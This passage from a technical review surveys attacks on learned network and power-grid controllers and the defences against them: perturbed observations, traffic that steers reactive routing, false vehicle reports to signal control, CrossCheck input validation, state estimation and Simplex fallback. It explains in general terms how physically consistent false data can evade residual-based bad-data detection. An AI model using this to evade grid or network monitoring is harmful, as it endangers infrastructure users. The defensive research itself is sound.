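| Random faults, new one every step | Partly below 90% | 33.7 | 0.004 | 405 | 304 |
| Estimated-gradient changes | Above 90% | 1.7 | 0.240 | 467 | 452 |
| Learned timing | Below 30% | 53.4 | 0.025 | 518 | 1,057 |

The agent withstood random faults fairly well, but it took many more actions to earn the same reward, and unnecessary switching can cost money. The crafted changes had even less effect, altering fewer than two actions in 1,000, and the new actions were comparatively close to the old ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 result in which small changes severely degraded a topology agent's performance, although the agents and attacks differed in several ways. Vulnerability evidently has to be measured separately for each agent.

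Only the attack with learned timing was devastating, and the test does not separate the effect of good timing from that of the zeros and very large numbers. Tjhay and colleagues describe both deliberate attacks as designed to escape human experts, but an expert would probably notice a very large number on a power line's display. Repeating the attack with changes limited to 10% would show how much timing alone contributes.

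The recovery measures need more work. The reward took about 390 to 530 steps to recover from every disturbance, including the one that changed almost no actions, so its recovery time barely distinguishes mild attacks from severe ones. Ordinary daily variation in the reward may account for much of that time. The recovery of the grid's state is more informative. After attacks with learned timing, the state took 1,057 steps, nearly four days, to recover as far as it would. Tjhay and colleagues have yet to set pass marks for any of these measures and propose to set them with the people who would rely on the system.

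### Steering a network with ordinary traffic

In the 1960s, people made free long-distance calls with "blue boxes", devices that reproduced the tones the telephone system used to control its switches. The phone companies stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Meier and colleagues argue that the internet has had similar protection because routers have mostly chosen paths without regard to the traffic on them. A network that reacts to its traffic loses this protection, since anyone with a connection can send traffic.

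The main example is Blink, a research system that detects failed paths quickly. It monitors a sample of 64 connections to each destination and reroutes the traffic if half of them show signs of a failure. In simulation, when an attacker supplied about 5% of the traffic to a destination, the attacker's connections made up half of the sample after about 200 seconds. The attacker could then fake a failure. This takes only ordinary computers, though attacking a popular destination would require a small network of hijacked ones.

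Meier and colleagues describe similar weaknesses in Pytheas, which adjusts video quality for groups of viewers, and PCC, which sets sending rates. False complaints from a few viewers can lower the quality for a whole Pytheas group. Someone on the path of a PCC connection can drop selected packets so that its rate keeps swinging by 5% in each direction. All three systems are vulnerable because they act on their measurements without verifying them. None of them is a neural network, but a neural network with the same inputs would be vulnerable too.

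The earlier example of sites A and B, which reach D directly or through C over links of capacity 1, shows how this might affect a policy such as DOTE. Suppose that A has had a demand of 5/3 and B a demand of 5/6 for the past hour, and that the policy has learned from its archive that the busier site usually stays busy. It therefore uses the best split for these demands, which sends half of A's traffic through C and the rest of the traffic directly, so that every link into D is 83% full. If a customer who accounts for half of A's demand then moves it to B, B's direct link receives 5/3 units, or 167% of its capacity. The 60/40 split from the earlier example would have carried either set of demands.

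The customer's traffic was real when the network measured it, so the customer has not falsified anything. However, this customer accounts for a third of all traffic, a share few outsiders could match on a large WAN. The customer would also have to keep moving that traffic as the policy caught up. Some operators can also limit such swings. Perry and colleagues describe WANs where software reports each application's demand to a broker, which passes the totals to the central controller and then enforces the rates the controller allocates.

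Later searches for the worst demands, such as the one by Namyar and colleagues, can set every demand in the network at once, so they probably overstate what one group of users could achieve.

Neural congestion controllers are not always more fragile than other controllers. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against several congestion controllers on an emulated network. In one test, the attacker distorted a delay measurement by up to 50%, which the researchers regard as a diagnostic rather than a realistic attack. In another, it varied the link's bandwidth within set limits, so the controllers received accurate measurements of difficult conditions.

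| Controller | Neural network? | Loss of link utilisation, distorted delay | Loss of link utilisation, varying bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Yes | 3% | 7% |
| Orca | Yes | 8% | 12% |
| Vegas | No | 10% | 17% |
| BBR | No | 15% | not tested |
| Cubic | No | not tested | 19% |

The neural controllers adjusted more precisely when the bandwidth changed, while fixed rules limited the others. Hè and colleagues' results for Sage, also a neural controller, seem to contradict this, but they measured regret, whereas the table shows how far each controller fell below its own normal performance. The designs also differ, since Orca adds a neural network to a conventional algorithm and Canopy's training includes formal verification. Adversarial training raised Orca's utilisation under attack from 85.5% to 91.7% and changed its ordinary performance by less than 1%, a much better trade-off than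 retraining achieved in Hè and colleagues' tests.

### Vehicles and phones as sensors

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin et al., 2018) examines I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Vehicles broadcast their position and speed, and I-SIG uses dynamic programming, a conventional optimisation method, to time the lights so that total delay is as low as possible. It contains no neural network. In tests at real intersections in Arizona and California, I-SIG had reduced delay by 26.6%.

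The attack was tested only in simulation, and it assumes a single vehicle that transmits a false position and speed. Digital signatures do not prevent this, because they confirm who sent a message but not whether it is true. One such vehicle raised total delay by up to 68.1%. I-SIG had cut delay by 26.6%, so at worst the attack left delay 23.4% higher than it was without the system (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234). In a simulation of a real intersection, with traffic counted from an hour of video, vehicles waiting to turn left blocked the lanes beside them. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

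I-SIG's roadside computer has only a few seconds for each calculation, so the developers had limited how far ahead it plans. This gave the last vehicle to arrive far too much influence, even though I-SIG typically balances the needs of over a hundred vehicles. Faster hardware could remove that flaw, but a second would remain until about 95% of vehicles have transmitters, which may take 25 to 30 years. Until then, I-SIG estimates the positions of vehicles without transmitters from those that report, so one false message can distort the estimate for many vehicles.

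*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) reviews published attacks on neural-network signal controllers and finds that most assume the attacker has the network's gradients, access to the reward used in training, a view of all the traffic or control of many vehicles. The paper describes a realistic attacker as one that sees only its own approach to the intersection and can send a limited number of false reports. Its review found no earlier study of such an attacker for traffic signals. The I-SIG attack is close, but it targets a conventional controller.

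In the best-known demonstration on a live service, published as a video in early 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones, all running Google Maps, along nearly empty streets, and the map showed a traffic jam. This involved no hacking. The phones sent accurate locations and speeds, and the error was treating each phone as a car. The video does not show whether a neural network processed the data, but any method that counts slow phones as slow cars would have produced the same result.

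### Attacks that could not happen

An attacker who can falsify readings in a grid control room to mislead a policy could presumably do more damage in other ways, such as operating the switches directly. Tjhay and colleagues answer that switching commands run through more secure systems than the measurements do. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) adds that false readings can hide the cause of the damage. Both points are plausible, but they depend on how a particular operator has secured its equipment, which a simulation cannot show.

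Simulated attacks may also produce readings that no real network could. If two lines bring 60 and 40 megawatts into a substation with a load of 100, an attacker allowed to change each reading by 10% could report 66, 44 and 90. A substation cannot have 110 megawatts arriving and 90 leaving, so a simple balance check would expose the attack.

Broda-Milian and colleagues tested how noticeable such changes are on a neural network that charges and discharges a building's battery. An attack that pushed the network towards the worst possible action at every step more than tripled electricity use but obviously distorted the readings. Smaller changes still did significant harm, and a statistical test could not distinguish the falsified readings from real ones, although the jumps between consecutive readings did stand out.

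They also found that the attack lost about three quarters of its effect when the controller had to choose from a fixed list of charging levels instead of a continuous range. Grid topology policies choose from lists too but may benefit less, because adjacent switching actions on a list may have nothing in common, whereas a neighbouring charging level is nearly as good as the right one.

The best answer to the criticism that these attacks are unrealistic is an attack limited to changes that could occur. *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) presents one against a neural network that forecasts how much capacity a mobile cell needs. The model doesn't choose paths, but its input is the users' own traffic. The attacker can add traffic, or withdraw some of their own, up to 10% of the cell's peak. They cannot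 alter past measurements and have to estimate what other users will do next.

On recorded traffic from Milan, the restricted attack raised the share of forecasts that fell short of demand from 2.9% to 10.5%. The forecaster's average loss, which also counts wasted capacity, rose to 2.4 times its original level. When Miermont and colleagues gave the attacker perfect knowledge of future traffic, the loss rose to 3.1 times its original level, so this unrealistic assumption inflated the increase by about half. The restricted attack still relies on some assumptions that favor the attacker. It needs devices that account for a tenth of peak traffic, and it simulates the attacker's predictions by adding noise to the real future values.

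On a second set of recordings, the same attack raised the share of shortfalls only from 2.3% to 4.4%. It moved the forecasts by a similar amount, but these forecasts were further above actual demand to begin with, so fewer fell below it. An operator can therefore reduce the effect of this kind of attack by keeping spare capacity, if it is willing to pay for that capacity even when there is no attack.

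## Checking inputs against the state of the network

A controller can receive false measurements without any attacker. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an outage on a large cloud WAN that began with a software update. The update introduced a timing bug into some of the regional programs that collect link status from routers and map the working links, so they sometimes finished a map before every router had reported. When another program combined the regional maps, the map of the whole network was missing about a third of the real capacity. The controller computed the best possible paths for that map, but the traffic did not fit, which caused throttling and congestion while working capacity went unused.

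Krentsel and colleagues studied the post-mortem reports on every major outage on this WAN from 2019 to 2024. Over a third of the outages came from incorrect inputs, more than from any other cause, though the paper does not give the number of outages. Their conference slides identify the WAN as Google's. In an earlier study of more than 100 outages at Google, incorrect inputs were not the leading cause, perhaps because the study is nearly a decade old and also covered networks without a central controller. A Userlane status page (2023) relays another cloud provider's account of a similar failure in its West Europe region, where automation wrongly identified links as failed and shut down enough of them to cause congestion.

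The controllers in the Google study were conventional, but a learned routing policy has the same weakness because it too depends entirely on its observation of the network. DOTE would not have reacted to the missing capacity, because capacity is not one of its inputs. It does depend on demand reports, and an error in those can degrade a neural network's output more than an optimisation program's.

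Suppose the two parallel links have capacities of 10 and 5, the true demand is 12, and a bug doubles the reported demand to 24. A program that minimises the load on the fullest link still sends two thirds of the traffic over the first link, because doubling the demand does not change the best split. Both links are 80% full, as they would be without the bug. The neural network from the earlier example, which sends a share of 0.5 + 0.02d over the first link, computes a share of 0.98 for d = 24. The first link then receives 11.8 units and overloads. Designers could prevent this failure by rescaling the inputs, but few bugs change every input by the same factor.

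Formal verification does not protect against incorrect inputs. *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) points out that verification and testing examine a system's output on the assumption that its input is correct. A proof that no link overloads for any demand up to 15 units protects the network only if the reported demand matches the actual demand.

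### Why plausibility checks missed the errors

Google's engineers checked the controller's inputs. In the outage with the missing capacity, one check confirmed that the map was not empty and another that no region was empty. Another check looked only for metropolitan areas that had lost all their routers, so it missed a bug that removed many, but not all, of the routers from many areas.

Stricter limits would have caught these errors but would also reject some accurate inputs. After a disaster that disables many routers, a map with a third of the capacity missing may be correct, and the controller needs it to route around the damage. The map alone doesn't show whether the capacity is really gone or a software bug left it out.

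Training a program on past data to recognise abnormal inputs has the same drawback, and the program can also learn relationships that hold only temporarily. In an example from the 2024 paper, a site's routers carry no traffic throughout the recording period, so a program could learn that all the traffic counters there are always equal. This stops being true as soon as the routers return to service. Krentsel and colleagues therefore compare the inputs with other measurements taken at the same time, using relationships that hold in any working network.

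### Collection, repair and validation

CrossCheck first collects three kinds of data directly from the routers. Byte counters record how much traffic each end of a link has sent or received. Status signals show whether each end detects the other. Forwarding tables show which paths traffic takes, so CrossCheck can calculate how much traffic each link should carry if the demand report is correct. The data goes into a separate database and bypasses the programs that prepare the controller's inputs, so a bug in those programs should not corrupt both the inputs and the data used to check them.

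The comparison relies on conservation of traffic. Traffic sent from one end of a link should arrive at the other, traffic entering a router should leave it, and the demands routed over a link should add up to the traffic on that link. On Google's WAN, these rules hold only approximately. Traffic into and out of a router matched within 0.21% for 95% of routers, and the counters at the two ends of a link matched within 4% for 95% of links. The load implied by the demand report was within 5.6% of the measured load for only 75% of links, mainly because paths can change during the measurement.

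In the repair step, CrossCheck chooses each link's load by a vote among up to five estimates. One comes from the demand report and two from the counters at the ends of the link. The other two come from balancing the traffic into and out of the router at each end, using the loads on all its other links. CrossCheck treats estimates within 5% of each other as equal and chooses the largest group.

Suppose a single flow of 9 units travels from A through B and C to D. The table shows the vote on the link from B to C when different measurements are wrong.

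| Fault | Demand report | Counters at B and C | Balance at B and C | Repaired load | Is the demand report consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand report too low | 6 | 9 and 9 | 9 and 9 | 9 | No, on any of the three links |
| One counter stuck at zero | 9 | 9 and 0 | 9 and 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Both counters stuck at zero | 9 | 0 and 0 | 9 and 9 | 9 | Yes |

Comparing a demand report with the counters along the path can show which of them is wrong. If the report gives 6 units while every counter reads 9, the error is in the report, but a single counter that reads 0 between neighbours that read 9 is itself wrong.

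The accuracy of the balance at a router depends on the accuracy of the measurements on its other links. CrossCheck therefore calculates the balance 20 times from randomly chosen estimates and gives the most common result a weight equal to its share of the 20. After each round of voting, it fixes the load on the link with the clearest majority and votes again on the rest, so that it can use reliable values to settle doubtful ones.

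The demand report is included in the vote, even though the aim is to test it, because it is the only one of the five estimates that is independent of the router counters. It therefore provides a vote against a fault that affects several counters at once.

Validation then compares the load implied by the demand report with the repaired load on every link. A few mismatches in one place suggest a counter fault that the repair missed, whereas a wrong demand report causes mismatches all along the affected paths. On Google's WAN, a link passes if the two loads differ by no more than about 5.6%, and the report passes if more than 71.4% of links do. Both thresholds come from two weeks of data from a period engineers believed to be healthy. CrossCheck set the 71.4% cutoff just below the lowest share of passing links in that period. To check the map, CrossCheck takes a majority vote on each link, counting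 four status signals and whether the repaired load is above zero.

As described in the 2024 paper, CrossCheck only raises an alarm. The operator chooses the response, which could be having the controller reuse the last good input or asking an engineer to step in.

### Four weeks on live data

Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck on Google's WAN for four weeks as a shadow deployment, in which it read live data but did not affect the network. They first had to correct for two harmless discrepancies. Some routers count packet headers but the demand reports do not, a difference of about 2%. Some traffic also leaves a data centre and returns to it without crossing the WAN. Another operator would probably find others.

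During the four weeks, a new software release counted every demand twice in one copy of the demand database. CrossCheck detected the error immediately, but the existing checks missed it, and it persisted for most of three days before staff noticed and reversed the release. The error caused no outage because that copy was used for capacity planning, not by the live controller. CrossCheck raised no false alarms, and each check took less than ten seconds.

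One detection out of one known error is very little evidence of the detection rate. A system that catches only one error in ten would still have a 10% chance of catching that one. Doubling every demand is also easy to detect, because it affects every link that carries traffic. There may have been other errors that neither CrossCheck nor the staff detected. In a test on past data, CrossCheck also caught a false input that had taken all of a router's healthy links out of service and caused an outage. This is a second real case, but Krentsel and colleagues had studied the network's outages before designing the system.

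The absence of false alarms is better supported, though four weeks is still a short period. A system that averaged one false alarm every eight days would have about a 5% chance of raising none in the roughly 25 healthy days. Operators would want false alarms to be much rarer than that. With a check every five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about three a day, while a rate of one in a million would mean about one every ten years.

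### Simulated errors

The simulations cover many more errors, using recorded demands from Google's WAN, Abilene and GEANT, and counters with artificial noise matching that on Google's WAN. When a simulated bug removed part of the demand, CrossCheck detected 74% of errors amounting to 2–3% of total traffic and all errors of 5% or more. The abstract's figure of 100% accuracy for errors as small as 5% matches the results for this type of error. When the bug raised some demands and lowered others, detection was slightly worse on Google's WAN and clearly worse on Abilene, which has only 12 routers. On a network that small, an increase in one demand often cancels a decrease in another on the same link.

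CrossCheck also tolerated many faulty counters, raising no false alarms until more than 30% of them read zero, or about 25% when the faults affected whole routers. The repair step is essential to this tolerance. On GEANT, with 30% of the counters faulty, CrossCheck wrongly rejected over 90% of correct demand reports without repair and under 2% with it. Missing forwarding tables are a more serious problem, since false alarms began when just over 4% of routers failed to supply theirs.

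Every simulated demand error changed at least 5% of the entries in the demand report. An error in a single entry could go undetected, however large it was. In an illustrative network from Krentsel and colleagues, the traffic between two sites crosses about 20 links. On a WAN with 1,000 links, roughly 36 more links than usual would have to fail the check to set off the alarm, because about 75% pass in normal operation and the alarm sounds at 71.4%.

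The proof that CrossCheck's accuracy improves exponentially with the number of links assumes that an error disturbs the same share of links in a large network as in a small one. That is reasonable for a bug in the software that collects all the demands, but a single false entry affects a smaller share of a larger network, so the proof does not cover that case.

### State estimation in power grids

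Control rooms in power grids have long used a similar check, called state estimation. A computer takes the readings from meters across the grid and calculates the voltages that best explain them. There are more readings than unknown voltages, so the readings also constrain one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard method, which finds the state x that minimises

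J = Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

where zᵢ is the reading of meter i, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read in state x under the laws of power flow, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The differences that remain between the actual and calculated readings are called residuals. If even the best state leaves J above a threshold, at least one reading is probably wrong. This is the bad-data test.

In the earlier substation example, the false readings were 66 and 44 megawatts arriving and 90 leaving. If each meter has a typical error of 2 megawatts, the closest balanced values are about 59.3, 37.3 and 96.7. Each reading differs from its balanced value by about 6.7 megawatts, which makes J about 33. With three readings and two unknowns, J would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time if the data were correct, so the test raises an alarm.

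The test cannot identify which meter is wrong, because all three residuals are the same size. In a full grid, readings from other meters usually help identify the faulty one. A common method removes the reading with the largest residual relative to its typical error, recalculates the state and repeats until the remaining readings pass. *Moving Target Defense* uses the same kind of test and notes that operators set the threshold to keep false alarms rare, much as CrossCheck does with its cutoff.

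Both methods also need to know how the network is connected. CrossCheck reads the paths from the forwarding tables, while a state estimator needs an accurate model of which lines and switches are in service. On the day of the August 2003 blackout in North America, a regional grid coordinator's state estimator could not assess the grid for hours. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* attributes this to human error and to the effect of a lost line on the calculations. A learned policy that takes topology actions would change the connections more often, and the estimator's model would have to reflect every change.

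### False data that fits together

If the three substation meters read 66, 44 and 110, the readings balance exactly and J is 0. The load may have grown to 110 megawatts, or all three readings may be false. The bad-data test measures how far the readings are from the nearest possible state of the grid, which need not be the true one. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* shows that, in a simplified linear grid model, false changes that fit the model leave the residuals unchanged.

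A better detector of the same kind does not remove this limit. Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that the limit comes from the test itself, not from how much an attacker knows. It also applies to neural detectors that look for inconsistent readings. Xiao and Weng call for defences that do not depend on consistency alone.

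Such an attack is still difficult. Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that an attacker would need to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres. The attacker would also have to falsify several meters, many of them at protected sites, or intercept their readings. Experienced staff might notice that something was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about a policy that acts on the readings without staff checking them first.

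Researchers have proposed additions to the standard test. The detector in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses constraints from the loops in the grid and separates false readings from normal ones better than methods based on data alone. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) notes that the standard test flags only large residuals, so it ignores readings that fit the model suspiciously well.

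CrossCheck has the same limit, which Krentsel and colleagues illustrate with a small example. Site A sends 100 units to D, and B sends 100 units to E, all through a common router. If the demand report instead shows A sending to E and B sending to D, the expected load on every link is still 100, so every counter matches the false report. Many such errors are possible on a large WAN, because one with 100 border routers has 10,000 pairs of entry and exit points but perhaps only 1,000 link loads to check them against. An ordinary bug that mixed up destinations could produce such a report, and a policy such as DOTE might respond by splitting traffic differently.

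Krentsel and colleagues discuss bugs, noise and hardware faults, but CrossCheck's assumptions do not cover deliberate falsification. They found no major outage in five years in which two of the three kinds of router data were wrong at the same time. That is good evidence about accidents, but an attacker could falsify several kinds together. Their proof that the repair step works covers false counters on any single link, and it assumes that the demand report, the paths and all other counters are correct.

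The simulations do not fill this gap either. Detection stayed at 100% when both the counters and the demand report were faulty, because random faults add mismatches. An attacker would choose changes that remove mismatches. CrossCheck would still make some attacks harder, since someone who can falsify only the demand reports would usually have to make them agree with counters on routers they do not control. It offers no protection against a customer who moves real traffic to mislead the policy, because the demand report and the counters would both be correct.

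## Unfamiliar conditions and the switch to a conventional controller

A learned policy can make poor decisions from accurate measurements if they describe conditions that never occurred in training. Such conditions include a new link, a sudden change in who sends traffic to whom, and a storm that brings down two power lines at once. Input checks correctly accept these measurements because they reflect the network's actual state. The operator therefore needs a way to detect when conditions fall outside the range the policy was trained on, and a conventional fallback controller that can take over.

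### Measured losses

The most direct evidence on DOTE comes from *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, which found that DOTE fell behind a conventional design on the least familiar demands. The researchers trained DOTE on 300 consecutive demand matrices from the first quarter of a large cloud provider's record. They then tested it on 100 later ones, which they picked either at random or for their distance from the average training matrix. The paper plots the gap but gives no percentage. The training set was small. If the matrices followed the five-to-ten-minute cycle of such controllers, 300 of them cover only a day or two, and a longer record might have included demands closer to the difficult ones.

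Traffic also drifts without any dramatic event. *LMTE* (2026) measured how drift affected FIGRET, a variant of DOTE with extra training against bursts, and the LMTE system itself. The researchers trained each system on either one quarter or the first three quarters of a traffic record, then tested it on the last 15%. The table shows how much worse each system performed when trained on only one quarter.

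| Network | System | Trained on first quarter | Trained on second quarter | Trained on third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | FIGRET | 10.5% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| Abilene | LMTE | 6.9% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| CERNET | FIGRET | 10.6% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| CERNET | LMTE | 7.8% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| GÉANT | FIGRET | 20.8% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| GÉANT | LMTE | 15.3% | 16.7% | 2.5% |

On CERNET, a Chinese research network, FIGRET did worst when trained on the most recent data, so the age of the training data does not explain all of the losses. Each version also had only a third of the usual training data, which probably accounts for part of every loss.

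Layout changes do the most harm to policies that assume a fixed layout. Liu and colleagues found that DOTE performed poorly when they shuffled the order of the paths, even though the network was the same. On a version of GÉANT with a changing topology, their own system, Geminet, came within 12% of the optimum on average and within 28% in 99% of cases. But when they trained Geminet on GÉANT and tested it on a Meta data centre and on a 197-node WAN, its performance dropped noticeably, and so did HARP's. Liu and colleagues have no precise definition of a "drastic" change of layout, so an operator cannot tell beforehand whether a planned extension counts as one. *Traffic Engineering in Large-scale Networks with Generalizable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), however, reports a design that carries over to different and much larger topologies.

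A policy's inputs strongly affect how well it handles unfamiliar networks. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Routing in Wireless Networks* (Manfredi, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on a simulated 64-node wireless network. Its inputs included distance to the destination and queue length, which mean the same thing in any network, but not the identity of each node. The policy worked without retraining on networks of 16 to 81 nodes and on the GÉANT layout. A version without the distance input performed poorly. *Dealing with Changes* (Bhavanasi, Pappone and Esposito) describes a policy with the topology built into its weights. After a simulated network lost many nodes, that policy could not relearn good routes, even with more exploration.

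In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) trained neural networks to imitate expert programs on a simulated power grid. The training data covered the intact grid and six versions of it, each with one line out of service. To test the networks on new layouts, they took out one of two other lines. A plain neural network matched the expert's action in 76.6% of cases on the familiar layouts but only 34.7% on the new ones. The match rate of a graph neural network fell less, from 78.5% to 65.1%.

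These figures exaggerate the harm to the grid. The plain network completed 83.7% of simulated days with the new outages, compared with 86.3% with the familiar ones, because several actions often work and the mismatches cluster on a few difficult days. However, the new outages were milder, since a grid without control completed 54% of days with them and 47% with the familiar ones. A fairer comparison is between a graph network trained on the new outages, which completed 92.7% of days, and one without that training, which completed 88.0%.

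Results from other simulated grids vary widely. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a plain PPO agent that normally survived 164 of 200 steps but lasted fewer than 50 on average after a forced line outage. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) found that a battery controller performed only modestly worse after the local grid it was trained on was rewired.

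### Noticing that conditions are unfamiliar

The simplest approach measures how far the current observation lies from the training data. A one-class support vector machine, a standard method, draws a boundary around most of the training cases and flags anything outside it. It uses only the policy's inputs, so it also flags unfamiliar conditions that the policy would handle well.

Another approach is to train several copies of the policy on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Training tends to make their outputs similar in conditions the data covers, but they can still differ elsewhere, so disagreement suggests unfamiliar conditions. The method misses unfamiliar conditions when all the copies make the same mistake.

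Conformal prediction uses a program's past errors to put a margin around its next forecast. Suppose a program forecasts how full the fullest link will be under the policy's traffic split. An engineer takes n recent cases that played no part in training and calculates the error in each:

sᵢ = actual utilisation − forecast utilisation

The margin q is then

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error

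where α is the share of misses that the operator accepts and the brackets mean rounding up. The actual utilisation should exceed the forecast by more than q in at most a share α of new cases. With 19 past cases and α = 10%, q is the 18th smallest error, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 6 percentage points, a forecast of 80% has an upper bound of 86%. An operator with a limit of 90% could leave the policy in charge at that forecast, but would switch to the fallback controller at a forecast of 85%, where the bound is 91%.

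The bound holds even with a poor forecasting program, as long as the new case comes from the same conditions as the 19 earlier ones. Unfamiliar conditions break that assumption, so the bound is least reliable when the operator most needs it. Repeated misses can still serve as a warning. If conditions haven't changed, the operator should expect about two misses in 20 intervals. Eight or more would occur by chance about once in 2,400 such periods, if the intervals were independent. But this warning comes only after the links have exceeded the bound at least eight times.

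*AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, CORDIS's progress report on the AI4REALNET project, lists conformal prediction among the project's work on uncertainty for power grids, railways and air traffic, but gives no results for it.

### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Training determines a neural network's outputs only where there is training data. Elsewhere, the outputs are whatever the weights happen to produce. Many policies convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two actions depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives the preferred action a probability of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. In a ReLU network, the scores change linearly once the inputs are far enough from the training data, so the gap usually keeps growing. The probability then approaches 100%, even though the network was never trained on such conditions.

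Comparing several copies does not always help. The policy from the earlier example sends a share of 0.5 + 0.02d of the demand d over the first of two parallel links, which have capacities of 10 and 5. Suppose five copies, all trained on demands near 8.3, have second coefficients ranging from 0.019 to 0.021. At a demand of 15, they send between 78.5% and 81.5% of the traffic over the first link. Their outputs differ by at most three percentage points, but all five load that link to about 120% of its capacity.

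A detector also misses any change that its inputs don't reflect. If the second link's capacity drops from 5 to 2, a policy such as DOTE still receives demands close to the training data, and all the copies produce matching splits. The utilisation forecast would reveal the problem only after traffic had overloaded the link.

### The 2020 test on video streaming

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such signals could be used to decide when a system should stop using its neural network. The learned policy was Pensieve, and the fallback controller was Buffer-Based, a simple conventional rule for picking bitrates. Six datasets, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial, gave 6 matched pairs of training and test data and 30 mismatched ones. Pensieve outperformed Buffer-Based on all the matched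 pairs, but on the mismatched pairs it usually did worse than Buffer-Based and sometimes worse than picking bitrates at random.

Rotman and colleagues compared three triggers for switching to the simple rule. The distance trigger summarised recent throughput and switched after a one-class support vector machine had flagged three steps in a row. The other two each used five neural networks, discarded the two outputs farthest from the average and measured how much the remaining three differed. One used outputs for the next action, and the other used estimates of future reward. They set the thresholds so that all three triggers performed equally well on familiar data.

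| Trigger | Training time | Time per decision | Result on the 30 mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms | Best minimum and best mean |
| Disagreement about actions | About 8 hours per copy | 3 ms | Mean worse than random choice |
| Disagreement about future reward | About 4 hours per copy | 4 ms | Best maximum |

All three versions improved on plain Pensieve in the minimum, mean and median. They did worse than Pensieve on familiar data, though still better than the simple rule. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the version based on disagreement about actions did worst because the copies had learned different but equally good policies. The copies disagreed even on familiar data, so the threshold for switching had to be high, and disagreement often stayed below it even when there was a real problem.

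Rotman and colleagues acknowledge that their results, which come from emulated networks, are preliminary. In their tests, the trigger that needed the least computation was also the safest. It may do less well in routing, where an observation can contain thousands of demands instead of a short history of one connection's throughput. Later work on streaming, such as *SafeSABR* (2026), corrects individual unsafe requests and uses the lowest bitrate when no option is safe.

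### The Simplex architecture

A late switch in video streaming costs the viewer a pause, but on a power grid it could cause a blackout. For systems of that kind, control engineers use a design known as the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller normally runs the system, a simpler and trusted controller stands ready, and a monitor decides which of them is in charge. If R is the set of states from which the trusted controller could still keep the system within its limits, the advanced controller may stay in charge only while

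every state that could follow its next decision lies in R

This condition does not depend on the policy's confidence, so a wrong policy cannot satisfy it by being confident. But it does require a sound estimate of R, which means knowing how fast conditions can worsen and how quickly the trusted controller takes effect.

Suppose the load on a power line can rise by 3 percentage points in each five-minute step, and the trusted controller needs two steps to stop the rise. If the monitor leaves the policy in charge for one more step, the load could rise by 3 points before the switch and 6 points after it, so the policy can stay in charge only while the load is at or below 91% of the line's limit.

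De Jong and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on their simulated grid. Their hybrid agents follow the neural network, checking each action in simulation, until a line exceeds its thermal limit and an expert program takes over. The greedy expert simulates the available actions and picks the best immediate one, while the N-1 expert also prepares for the loss of a line. The table shows results for the plain neural network under the unfamiliar outages.

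| Controller | Days completed |
|---|---|
| No action | 54.2% |
| Neural network alone | 83.7% |
| Greedy expert alone | 86.3% |
| Neural network with simulation check | 87.9% |
| N-1 expert alone | 93.1% |
| Checked network, then greedy expert | 93.2% |
| Checked network, then N-1 expert | 94.5% |

Both combinations did better than either of their parts alone. They also save time, because the N-1 expert needs 4.7 seconds per decision and the neural network less than a millisecond. But a Simplex monitor would have switched before the line exceeded its limit, while these combinations switch afterwards, which can work only because lines tolerate a short overload.

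Some grid agents stay idle until a line nears its limit, including the one in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026). This saves computation, but it puts the learned policy in charge in the stressed conditions where the Simplex architecture would rely on the trusted controller.

Finding a trusted controller for a large grid is difficult. In Dogoulis and Cordy's tests on the 14-substation grid, an exhaustive search one step ahead completed all five weeks, while a plain PPO agent averaged 1,679 of the 2,017 steps in a week. On their largest grid, a modified 118-bus system with an opponent that cuts lines, the best method was an adapted competition winner with hand-written safety rules. It averaged 718 steps, compared with 435 for their own agent and 113 for PPO. Lasting little more than a third of the week is not good enough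 for a controller of last resort, but these agents could only change the topology, whereas a real control room can also change generation.

### When the network is too busy for the simpler method

On the internet, the trusted method could be an optimisation program or shortest-path routing, which ignores how busy each path is. Suppose the first of the two parallel links, which have capacities of 10 and 5, is the shortest path and therefore receives all the traffic. The table shows the load on the fullest link.

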